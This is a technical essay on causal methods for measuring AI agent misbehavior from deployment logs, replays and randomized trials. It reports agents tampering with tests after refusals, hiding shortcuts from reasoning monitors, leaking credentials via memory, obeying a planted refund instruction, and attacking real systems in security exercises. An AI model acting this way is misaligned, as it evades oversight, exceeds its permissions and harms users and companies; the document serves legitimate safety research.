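A learned summary is meant to keep the information that matters for confounding and discard the rest. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study exposures that are features of a text, such as the politeness of an email. Because the text always reveals the exposure, adjusting for all of it leaves no overlap. They train a language model to predict from each text the outcome if the feature is present and the outcome if it is absent, then adjust only for these two predictions. In the derivation above, this works because texts with the same pair of predictions have the same $m_0$, so the confounding term disappears.

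To test the method, Gui and Veitch simulated outcomes for 10,685 real product reviews. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time, compared with at most 2% for intervals from the outcome predictions alone. They also applied the method to consumer complaints about financial companies. Polite complaints were 3.8 points less likely to get a timely response before adjustment, but after adjustment politeness raised the chance by 20 points.

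For an angry user, the method would estimate the effect of the tone while holding fixed the parts of the message that also depend on other things, such as what the user wants. This is narrower than the effect of meeting an angry user. Rare misbehavior is another obstacle, because a model trained on only a few dozen violations will predict them badly. The summary must also use only text from before the exposure, so that later information doesn't leak into it. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* notes a similar leak in models that score an agent's individual steps. Their scores contain information about the future because their training labels often come from completed runs.

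### What to report

The most useful diagnostics show how much of the result depends on a few sessions. For the "no denials" regime, they would be:

| | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with no denials | 36,000 | 33,720 |
| Sessions with a search among them | 2,400 | 120 |
| Largest weight | 8.3 | 167 |
| Effective sample size | 28,000 | 2,800 |
| Recorded violations | 912 | 684 |
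| Effective number of violations | 633 | 38 |
| Estimate | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Estimate with weights capped at the 99th percentile | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The effective number of violations is the effective sample size calculated from only the sessions with violations. When misbehavior is rare, it indicates the estimate's precision better than the effective sample size of all sessions does. Twelve of the 684 violations account for more than half of the estimate, even though the overall effective sample size is 2,800.

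An analyst should also report these checks:

- **The sum of the weights.** For each regime, the plain weights should add up to about the total number of sessions. When searching agents always met a later denial, the weights for "no denials" added up to only 80,000, which reveals the missing group.
- **Exposure probabilities at each step.** Plot them separately for denied and undenied requests, and state how well the model predicts denials in sessions it was not fitted to.
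- **Sessions and violations over time.** Count how many remain on each regime after 10, 20 and 50 steps.
- **Exclusions.** State how many sessions were dropped and how they differ from the rest.
- **Richer summaries.** Repeat the analysis with more detail from the transcript. If the estimate keeps moving while the effective sample shrinks, the log probably can't settle the question.

Fixing the thresholds in advance helps. Kireyev's main results include only combinations with at least 500 refusals, an effective sample of at least 100 refusals, and an interval no wider than 12 points.

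When a log fails these checks, the operator can create the missing comparisons by randomizing some of what agents encounter, with a minimum probability for each option. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, use such a minimum when choosing which of an agent's decisions to rerun. The minimum can't be too small, because a decision with a one-in-twenty chance of selection gets a weight of 20 if it is selected.

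## Wrong labels, linked sessions and changing agents

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct, that each session is independent of the others, and that one agent policy produced them all. These assumptions often fail in deployment logs. Operators also stop some sessions because they look risky, and may keep a log only when something has gone wrong.

### A judge that looks harder after a denial

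Large logs contain too many transcripts for people to read, so investigators usually have another language model score them. This judge will miss some violations and flag some sessions that have none. If its error rates are the same with and without a denial, the estimated effect shrinks toward zero but normally keeps its sign. The errors are a bigger problem when their rates depend on the risky state. For example, a denial in the transcript may make the judge more likely to notice a breach of permissions, or the operator may send sessions with security alerts to a stronger judge.

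Suppose 5% of sessions contain a violation, whether or not they contain a denial:

| | With a denial | Without a denial |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of violations the judge catches | 90% | 60% |
| Share of clean sessions the judge flags | 2% | 0.5% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all sessions | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all sessions | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Violation rate according to the judge | 6.4% | 3.5% |

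Denials appear to raise misbehavior by 2.9 percentage points when they have no effect at all.

The errors are easy to undo if we know how large they are. If $p$ is the judge's rate, $c$ the share of violations it catches and $f$ the share of clean sessions it flags, the true rate is

$$\frac{p-f}{c-f}$$

This gives 5% in both columns. To estimate $c$ and $f$, people have to check a sample of sessions with denials and another without, and both samples must include sessions the judge did not flag. This takes many reviews when violations are rare. A random sample of 1,000 sessions without a denial would contain about 50 violations, so the estimated catch rate of 60% would have a standard error of 7 points. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected violation rate a standard error of about 0.6 points. A single figure for agreement with human reviewers can't replace $c$ and $f$, because a judge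 that never flagged anything would agree with the reviewers 95% of the time here.

Another remedy is to hide the exposure from the judge. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied trading agents in a simulated market, with and without a gate that could block their requests. Two reviewers screened 576 rounds of trading without knowing which condition each came from, and agreed on 563. Hiding a denial is harder if the judge needs it to decide whether an edit was allowed. It is feasible when the outcome includes only actions that would be unauthorized with or without the denial, as in the target trial described earlier.

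A fixed rule can replace the judge for some violations. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) put unique strings in credential files and counted a violation whenever one of them appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in the record of its tool calls. The rule is the same in every condition, but it catches only the kinds of violation that someone anticipated.

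Judges also mislabel states. A judge that reads the whole transcript may label a user hostile because the agent later broke a rule, which makes the exposure label depend on the outcome. The judge should therefore see only the text up to the point it is labeling. Errors in labeling a confounder also bias the estimate. In the log of 100,000 sessions, suppose the judge misses 30% of the searches for workarounds and makes no other mistakes. G-computation then gives an effect of 8.6 points. The true effect is 7.2 points and the direct comparison gives 9.9, so more than half of the bias remains.

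### Shortcuts that the reasoning does not mention

A judge can also read the agent's written reasoning, which sometimes contains an explicit plan to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended further work on this kind of monitoring but warned that it might be fragile.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run unconnected with any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to the main results, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

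On these figures, a judge that relied on the agent's reasoning could have mistaken a rise in shortcuts for a fall. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, the agent mentioned about 89 in its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the solutions suggest, there were 126 at the end and the agent mentioned 80 of them, so the judge would have reported a 10% fall.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although one small run isn't enough to estimate how large the change would be elsewhere.

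A study of denials can be misleading if the model is more open about its shortcuts in one group of sessions than in another. If a new version mentions fewer of them in its reasoning, a judge that relies on that reasoning will catch fewer violations from the day of the update. This problem may be growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in pre-deployment tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. An investigator can still use the agent's reasoning to find sessions worth reading, but should score misbehavior from what the agent did.

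### When one session creates another's risky state

G-computation and weighting, as described so far, also assume no interference, meaning that whether one session meets a risky state has no effect on the outcome of another. Shared files, memory and other agents can all let one session affect another. If 20 sessions can affect one another and each may or may not meet a denial, every session has more than a million potential outcomes instead of two.

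Suppose sessions come in pairs that share a memory store, and the system denies a request in a random half of all sessions. After a denial in the earlier session, the agent saves a note describing a workaround. In the later session, the agent misbehaves 10% of the time if it finds such a note and 2% of the time if it doesn't, whether or not the system denies a request in that session. Later sessions with and without a denial then have the same violation rate, 6%, so comparing them misses the harm that denials cause. If the system never denied anything, there would be no notes and the rate would be 2%.

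Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether ordinary memories can make an agent less safe even when no attacker is involved. In one of their examples, a developer asks an agent to write a script that checks whether a service is working, and the agent saves a note on how to do the check. In a later session, the agent follows the note and exposes credentials.

Plotting violations over time would not isolate the effect of memory. The researchers first gave an email agent 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company, covering the months before its collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, as emails became more frequent and their subjects more sensitive. The researchers therefore held the requests fixed and varied only the memory:

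1. Reset the agent and build its memory from the first $\ell$ interactions.
2. Give it a fixed set of 40 test requests, without letting it save anything from them.
3. Give the same requests to the same model, with the same settings but no memory.
4. Count a memory-induced violation if a judge flags the answer with memory, does not flag the answer without memory, and the unsafe content can be traced to a retrieved memory.
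5. Repeat this after every 200 further interactions.

The experiments used invented records from a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions, as well as Enron mailboxes. The rate of memory-induced violations typically rose as memory grew in designs that searched widely through old material, and reached about 30% to 50% on the invented records. It mostly stayed between 10% and 20% in a design that favored recent items. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the upward trend, so the stored content seems to matter more than its order.

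The researchers chose requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, so these percentages do not represent rates in ordinary use. A randomly chosen set of requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

The paired comparison can also attribute random failures to memory. If memory had no effect and a random 10% of answers were unsafe, only the answer with memory would be unsafe in 9% of pairs. Requiring a link to a retrieved memory should remove many of these false cases, but the count still omits pairs in which memory prevented a violation. The judge could also introduce error, because it has retrieved memories to read in only one of the two runs. It agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of 855 pairs, but this pooled figure doesn't show whether it made more mistakes when it had memories to read.

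A second experiment detected exposed credentials by the unique strings in credential files, without using the judge. It tested 20 requests on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms whose agents work inside the user's own computing environment. The researchers filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless developer conversations. Agents exposed credentials more often as the amount of memory grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, which with 20 requests would be a difference of four cases. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. No agent flagged the unsafe behavior.

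Agents can also affect one another without sharing memory. In the simulated market of Li and colleagues, ten agents took turns trading and sending messages, so each could face conditions that another had just created. Their instructions assigned them roles in manipulative schemes. In one run, the gate repeatedly blocked attempts to sell a newly launched token, while messages promoting it continued. Later the gate let a request through, and the seller's token balance changed. But the log did not link individual requests to balance changes, so it was not enough to establish that this request caused the change.

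One remedy is to treat each group of linked sessions as a single unit. An analyst could compare companies whose agents face many denials with companies whose agents face few, as long as nothing passes between the companies. This captures effects that spread through memory, but leaves far fewer units. Li and colleagues counted their 576 rounds of trading as eight independent runs, because each round depended on the ones before it.

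An analyst can instead analyze sessions individually and add the inherited notes and files to each session's recorded history. This requires a log of what each session retrieved and which session wrote it. The analyst can then estimate the effect of a denial given what earlier sessions left behind. In the example of paired sessions, that effect is correctly zero for the later session, but it doesn't include the harm done by the notes. To include that harm, the analyst has to follow both sessions, apply the regime to them, and treat each note as a possible effect of an earlier denial.

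### Several agents under one name

Operators change models, instructions and tools while a log accumulates. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, describes a model based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's list *Model cards* includes one for Gemini 3.8 Flash dated September 2. If an operator adopts every release, a few months of logs could come from several agent policies.

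An update can confound the effect of denials, as described earlier, but pooling can mislead even when every version meets denials equally often:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Violation rate with a denial | 6% | 1% |
| Violation rate without a denial | 2% | 1% |
| Effect of a denial | 4 points | 0 points |

The pooled effect of 3.6 points correctly describes the past mix of sessions, but an operator who now runs only the new version would gain nothing by preventing denials.

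Stratifying by version, which means estimating the effect separately for each one, answers the operator's question but gives less precise estimates. Splitting a log equally among ten versions makes each interval about three times as wide, and the version in current use often has the fewest sessions. We would expect only one violation in the new version's first 100 sessions. A change in the instructions or tools also creates a new version, so three models, four sets of instructions and five sets of tools could produce 60 versions.

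A compromise is to use a model that pulls each version's estimate toward the average of all versions, more strongly when the version has few sessions. This works well when versions behave similarly, but if a new version behaves very differently, its estimates stay too close to the old ones until enough sessions accumulate.

G-computation allows another compromise because it separates the agent policy $\pi$ from the environment $q$. If only the model has changed, the analyst can pool old logs to estimate how the permission system responds to a given request after a given history, and query the new model for its actions. However, the new model may make requests that earlier ones never made, and the old logs contain no responses to those. If the tools change instead, $q$ changes while the model stays the same, so old logs can't simply be pooled to estimate $q$.

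None of this is possible unless the log identifies the version. Li and colleagues' original configuration files recorded neither the code revision nor whether the gate was on, so they had to record each run's condition separately, and they treated comparisons between conditions as descriptive. A change can go unnoticed even when the labels are complete. Wang and colleagues point out that records with the same structure can have different meanings, so "access denied" may cover different events after a tool update.

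Very long sessions can begin under one version of the agent and end under another. If the update happened on a fixed date, the analyst can end follow-up at that point and treat the session as interrupted. The update's timing is usually unrelated to what the agent was doing, so the interruption is relatively harmless.

### Sessions that a monitor stops

Monitors, in contrast, stop sessions because of what the agent is doing. Suppose a monitor rates 300 of 1,000 sessions with a denial as high-risk, and 100 of 1,000 sessions without one. If the monitor never intervened, 40% of high-risk sessions and 2% of the others would end in a violation. But it stops 80% of the high-risk sessions first:

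| Analysis | With a denial | Without a denial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the monitor stopped nothing | 13.4% | 5.8% | 7.6 points |
| Stopped sessions dropped | 5.0% | 2.8% | 2.2 points |
| Stopped sessions counted as free of violations | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.2 points |
| Remaining high-risk sessions counted five times | 13.4% | 5.8% | 7.6 points |

The 1.2-point figure correctly measures how much denials increase completed violations while this monitor is running, which may be what an operator who intends to keep the monitor wants to know. A developer who wants to know how denials affect the agent's own behavior needs the 7.6-point figure. Dropping the stopped sessions gives an estimate of neither effect.

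The weights for sessions that end early recover the 7.6 points because one in five high-risk sessions continued and the log included the monitor's rating. But many monitors stop every session above a fixed score. If this one had stopped every high-risk session, the remaining sessions would have a violation rate of 2% with or without a denial, and the estimated effect would be zero. Weights could not correct this because positivity would fail, with no high-risk sessions left to weight. We could conclude from the log only that the violation rate without the monitor is between 1.4% and 31.4% with a denial, and between 1.8% and 11.8% without one.

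An operator can fill this gap by running the monitor where a violation can do no damage and having it record its decisions without acting on them. Sessions from before the monitor was introduced may also help if the agent's version and work have stayed the same.

Time limits cause less trouble if every session stops after the same number of steps and the outcome covers only those steps. Spending limits cause more trouble because an agent that meets a denial may use up its budget on further attempts. Sessions with denials then end sooner, which leaves less time to observe a violation. The model of early endings should therefore include the remaining budget.

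### Logs that survive only after an incident

Selection can also happen after a session ends, when the operator decides which logs to keep. If the operator keeps only logs of sessions with violations, an investigator may find that 80% of those sessions contained a denial. That would suggest a link between denials and violations if 20% of all sessions contained a denial, but not if 80% did. The investigator can't tell which is true from the remaining logs.

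A rule that keeps logs after any security event can reverse the result. Suppose 20% of sessions contain a denial and 5% contain a violation, with no connection between the two. The operator keeps a log if it contains either. Among the kept logs, 5% of those with a denial contain a violation, compared with 100% of those without a denial, because the operator deleted every log with neither. Denials then appear to prevent nearly all misbehavior. Weighting the kept logs can't correct this, since sessions with neither event had no chance of being kept.

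In the study by Li and colleagues, requests got a verdict and a suspected category of misconduct only when the gate was on, so the records can't show how often the same kinds of request occurred without it. The gate's labels also can't be used to measure its accuracy, because the same system produced both the category and the verdict.

Selection does little harm if the operator keeps a random share of ordinary sessions and records how large that share was. In the log of 100,000 sessions, the operator could keep all 6,800 with violations and 1% of the other 93,200, giving each ordinary session kept a weight of 100. This would retain about 8% of the log. The estimated violation rate for sessions with two denials would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise from 0.2 to about 0.8 percentage points. The operator has to choose the ordinary sessions at random when they end,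 before anyone has reason to look for a particular kind of case. If a judge decides which sessions count as violations, most of those it misses will be deleted, but the random 1% will still contain a few, which the operator can use to estimate how many the judge missed.

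## Replaying sessions from the same state

The methods described so far search a log for sessions that happen to be comparable, whereas replay creates comparable sessions. An investigator restores a recorded session to a chosen point, with the same context, files and permissions, and runs the agent from there many times. Some runs continue unchanged, and others continue after a single change. Because all the runs share one history, any difference in outcomes comes from the change or from chance.

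Suppose a coding agent asked to edit a settings file, was refused, and later tampered with a test. We restore the session to the moment before the system replied. In 200 runs the system refuses again, and the agent tampers in 24 of them, or 12%. In another 200 the system carries out the edit, and the agent tampers in 6, or 3%. From this point in the session, the refusal raises the chance of tampering by 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 14. The investigator doesn't need a record of how hard the task was, because it is the same in both sets of runs. Positivity is also less of an obstacle, because the investigator can use a copy of the system to grant requests that the real system would always refuse.

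The 9 points apply to one moment in one session. Restoring many randomly chosen sessions and rerunning each a few times usually gives a better estimate of the average over all such requests than rerunning one session thousands of times.

### What to change

An investigator can change different parts of a session, and each change answers a different question:

| Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|
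| Nothing | How likely was misbehavior from this point? |
| Draw the agent's action again from the same model | Did this choice affect how the session ended? |
| Replace an observation, such as a refusal | Did this part of the environment make misbehavior more likely? |
| Substitute another model | Would another agent policy have acted differently here? |

Resampling an action can't show that the environment caused the misbehavior, because every sample comes from the same context. To test that, the investigator has to replace the observation. The replacement has to fit the rest of the transcript, or the agent may react to the contradiction instead.

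The length of the rerun affects what a comparison between models measures. If each model takes only its next action, the comparison measures tendency in a fixed state. If the run continues for fifty steps, each model's actions also affect which states it encounters later, so the result combines tendency with state exposure.

### Finding the step that mattered

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source tool for making such changes. Its causal model of a session alternates actions and observations, as before, and adds a function that scores the final outcome between 0 and 1. The tool can resample an action, force a particular one, replace an observation, edit the earlier context, or switch models from some step onward.

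In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The tool looks for the step responsible by keeping everything before a given step as recorded, resampling that step and running the session onward many times. Resampling the decision often prevents the refund, but resampling the confirmation never does because the agent has already issued it.

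Redrawing one step also redraws all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because it gives the agent another chance at the decision. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In the refund case, that step is the decision. But every redraw of the decision comes after the same planted instruction, so measuring the instruction's contribution would require removing it and rerunning the session.

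Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known causes. In a three-step model, it correctly identified the middle step as decisive. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Redrawing one step at a time counted their shared responsibility twice, but Shapley values divided it almost equally, at 0.44 and 0.45, and gave about zero to a third, irrelevant step. These tests show that the calculations work, but not how well the method would do on real failures with real tools.

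Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, examines the complication using a four-step artificial model. Each of the first three steps is a coin toss. Step 4 copies step 2 with a probability of 90% and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4, and in the recorded run it was 1. The table shows how much redrawing each step changes the outcome on average:

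| Step | Role | Later steps use new random draws | Later steps reuse the recorded draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Retrieves information | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Acts on the information | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random draws, step 1 looks exactly as important as step 2. Reusing the recorded draws removes this error, but doing so is difficult with a language model because the same random number can select different words once the contexts differ. Reusing the draws can also hide a real influence. In about one run in ten, step 4 reverses step 2, so the two influences cancel and the measured effect of step 2 is zero.

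In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always selected step 4, while the largest effect with reused draws was at step 2 in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since one identifies where the outcome became fixed and the other which choice made the difference. Mahale adds that redrawing reveals nothing about a step where the model always does the same thing, so an agent that tampered with a test after every refusal would show no effect at the tampering step.

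### Changing what the agent observes

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao and colleagues replaced observations in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks through text commands. A quarter of the way through a task, the harness showed the agent an outdated observation without changing the household. The agent always chose its most probable next word, so identical inputs were meant to produce identical runs.

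On 75 test tasks, the agent succeeded in 61 with correct observations and in 45 when the observation was two actions out of date. The model, the task and the earlier history were the same, so the outdated observation accounts for the drop. This comparison measured task success, but the same design would work for misbehavior.

The main experiment tested a remedy called refresh, in which the harness makes an extra "look" request and gives the agent the current observation. Two branches continued from the same point, one with a refresh and one without. A rescue is a task that succeeds only with the refresh, and a harm is one that succeeds only without it. Across 106 tasks, an immediate refresh produced 17 rescues and 10 harms when the observation was outdated, and 2 rescues and 6 harms when it was correct. With outdated observations, the refresh therefore changed the outcome of 27 tasks, although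 the average gain was only 6.6 points.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a simple statistical rule to decide when to refresh. They tested it on 300 runs, with each of 75 tasks run under four observation conditions. Success rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, a gain of 3 points (95% interval 0.67 to 5.67). The rule rescued 11 runs and harmed 2, and it never intervened when the observation was correct.

One of their controls is useful for studying refusals. In a separate set of tasks with outdated observations, refreshing the observation rescued ten tasks. Eight of those were also rescued when the harness requested the refresh but hid the result, so most of the benefit evidently didn't depend on the new information. A refusal adds a message and a turn as well as blocking an action, so an investigator should also test a neutral message at the same point.

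Counting rescues and harms is harder when the agent's output is random. Suppose the refresh has no effect and both branches succeed 70% of the time. Then 21% of pairs would look like rescues and another 21% like harms. Pairs of unchanged reruns show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

### How many reruns are enough

Unchanged reruns are also the right baseline for a session that went wrong. In the settings-file example, the recorded session ended in tampering, but only 12% of the unchanged reruns, which kept the refusal, did. Comparing the recorded violation with the 3% rate after a granted request would make the refusal seem to cause almost all of the tampering.

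Good behavior can also be due to chance. In one of the 2026 security incidents, an internal research model at Anthropic recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, for up to ten actions per run, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs.

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured how reproducible such estimates are. The study restored 43 ALFWorld runs at four points each. At every point, it tried the recorded action and four alternatives, and continued 16 times from each with the same model. If $p(a)$ is the chance of finishing the task after action $a$, the effect of the recorded action is

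$$p(a^{\text{recorded}})-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}p(a_k)$$

Zhang then repeated the experiment with new random draws, for a total of 27,520 continuations. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.74, but their rankings of the 172 points correlated at only 0.33. A few large effects probably account for the higher figure, while the order of the many small ones is mostly noise. In the second set, only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. A ranking of "most responsible steps" based on 16 reruns each therefore deserves little trust.

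Zhang also tried to repair 30 failed runs. One method chose the point where the agent had been least confident, then used the first set of reruns to select the best alternative action there. In the second set, that alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the recorded action. Choosing the point at random did nearly as well, with a difference of 3.3 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3). So finding a change that would have made a failed session succeed is only weak evidence that the original mistake occurred at that point.

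Changes in rare misbehavior take many more reruns to detect. An investigator needs about 1,100 reruns under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%.

### New models in old conversations

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses model substitution to predict how a new model will behave after release. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. A language model then scores the new replies for known kinds of misbehavior, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.

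Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, write $X\to Y$ for model $X$ replying in conversations that came from model $Y$. This notation fits the earlier distinction between exposure and tendency, because $X\to Y$ combines the tendency of $X$ with the state exposure of $Y$. If $r$ is the misbehavior rate and the reruns are faithful, the difference between two models is

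$$r(X)-r(Y)=\underbrace{r(X\to Y)-r(Y\to Y)}_{\text{tendency}}+\underbrace{r(X\to X)-r(X\to Y)}_{\text{exposure}}$$

For the invented agents A and B from earlier, this is the split that changes tendency first, with −0.30 points for tendency and +0.38 for exposure. Before releasing B, its developer could measure only the tendency part, because the exposure part requires sessions that B has produced itself. The developer would therefore expect an improvement.

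Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. For example, their simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools in 198 of every 100,000 replies, close to the 207 observed after release and up from 65 with GPT-5.2. The simulation used conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, so most of this increase seems to be due to the new model's own tendency to lie about tools.

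The forecasts were good at predicting whether rates would rise or fall. For banned content whose rate changed by at least half, they were right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. They were worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the old rates would continue did about as well on average, partly because many rates barely changed.

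The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of these errors, Williams and colleagues also reran GPT-5.4 in its own conversations. Any difference between these reruns and its real behavior comes from an unrealistic rerun environment, and any difference between these reruns and those in GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the earlier text. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

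That is reassuring for chatbots, where users supply much of what the model reads. An agent writes far more of its own context and changes the files it later works with, so old sessions are probably less representative of the states a new agent will encounter. In the ChatGPT study, OpenAI also generated only one reply per conversation, which leaves out most of the effect a model's outputs have on its later inputs.

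Real conversations have one clear advantage over artificial tests, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it answered yes for 5.1% of simulated deployments, 5.4% of real ones, and about 99% or more of each group of conventional tests.

### Anthropic's incident reruns

Anthropic used several kinds of replay to investigate security exercises in which Claude models had attacked real systems. In one set of reruns, Anthropic changed what Claude Opus 4.7 had read. The model kept interacting with the real company's system in about 69% of reruns with the original transcript, and in 67% after Anthropic added a record showing that the company was a genuine business. The rate fell to 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a stronger note from the operator.

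The model and the earlier history were the same throughout, which is good evidence that the missing notice contributed to the behavior. The model is still partly responsible, because it had not checked whether it had permission. Claude Mythos 5 responded differently. In reruns from one point in its transcript, adding evidence that the target was real raised the share in which the model acknowledged that it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted against the target about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route.

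Anthropic also put other models into the recorded sessions just before the harmful actions and sampled one turn from each. The approximate shares that did not proceed were:

| Model that produced the session | That model itself | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 always held back in replays of one session and almost never did in replays of another, so no single number describes its tendency to hold back. Its overall record would depend heavily on which of these states it reached.

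The most widely reported figures come from a different experiment, in which Anthropic ran each model through a simulated exercise based on the incidents, with an automated auditor controlling the environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Each run started from the beginning rather than from a restored transcript, so each model produced its own history.

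The large gap is strong evidence that the models' policies differ, since the scenario was the same. It doesn't show whether the newer models avoided tempting states or acted better once in them. Anthropic's review of the runs suggests they did both. The newer models concluded less often that the exercise was simulated, and when they did conclude this, they were less likely to cause severe harm.

The absolute rates are harder to interpret because the auditor tried to provoke misbehavior, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions occur in deployment. In every harmful run, the model also believed, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way.

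### What replay cannot restore

Some actions cannot be undone. If a rerun sends an email or deletes a customer's record, it causes real harm, and the next rerun no longer starts from the same state. Shah's tool therefore uses only mock tools with reproducible results. OpenAI keeps unreleased models away from live systems because a rerun could cause the harm it was meant to predict.

OpenAI's alternative is to have another language model simulate the tool results. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 internal sessions with a coding agent. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. When a language model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. They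 also note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior, so a simulator that left them out could make an agent look safer than it is.

Replays also need a simulator for users, live websites and other agents, as g-computation did. The investigator should rerun the unchanged condition in the simulator too, and compare the changed reruns with these unchanged reruns instead of the original log. Otherwise the simulator's errors would affect only one side of the comparison and make it misleading.

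Even the model's output may not be exactly reproducible. Mahale cites an experiment in which the same prompt, with the model set to choose its most likely output, produced 80 different responses in 1,000 attempts because server load varied. Rerunning a session several times without changes shows how much of this variation to expect.

Text written by the original model may also lead a substituted model to continue a plan that it would never have started. Anthropic found a related effect with Mythos 5's own text. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns came after it. Restoring the session at an earlier point reduces the influence of the original model's text, but lets the histories diverge.

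Finally, the choice of sessions can favor one model. Suppose two models misbehave equally often overall, but in different states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Model H | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |

Both states are equally common, but if an investigator replays only sessions in which G misbehaved, 80% of them will be in state 1. G then misbehaves in 17% of reruns and H in 8%, so G looks twice as bad. Anthropic chose its replay points because the original models were about to misbehave there, which probably exaggerates how much better the other models are. An investigator can avoid this bias by replaying a random sample of all sessions that reached the risky state, including those that ended well. The investigator can also use sessions from both models to check whether the comparison depends on which model produced the history.

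## Randomizing what the agent encounters

Replay compares branches of a past session. An operator can also make the comparison as new sessions run, by randomizing what the agent encounters next. For example, a permission system could deny each request to edit a settings file with 50% probability.

### What a coin toss settles

Exchangeability then holds by design. Task difficulty, the user's intent and the agent's plans may all affect misbehavior, but none of them can affect the coin toss. Positivity also holds for the conditions the coin assigns, at the points where the operator tosses it. The operator knows the exact exposure probability, so there is no need to model it. With a fair coin, the weight for a single toss is always 2, whereas the largest weight in the altered log was 167.

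This protection covers only what the coin toss determines. If an analyst compares denied and undenied sessions only among those where the agent later searched for workarounds, the bias from holding the search fixed returns. Long regimes also remain a problem, because only about one session in a trillion would get through 40 fair tosses without a denial.

Randomization does not establish consistency. If the randomized denial disappears when the agent tries again, its effect may differ from that of a denial that a security rule keeps enforcing. Randomization also does not prevent interference, because an agent assigned to the denial can still save a note that changes what happens in another session. It does not make an artificial environment resemble deployment either, so even a perfectly randomized sandbox experiment estimates effects only for the tasks and histories in that sandbox.

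### A coin toss at every eligible step

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) adapt a design from health research called the micro-randomized trial, which repeatedly randomizes whether the same person receives treatment. They define in advance which points in a session are eligible for intervention, such as every proposed tool call. At each eligible point, the harness records the history so far, including the agent's proposed action, and randomizes whether to intervene.

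An early intervention can change how many eligible points a session reaches and what they look like. Each new assignment is still random given the history up to that point, so researchers can use one set of sessions to study many points. The method needs only the agent's recorded inputs and outputs.

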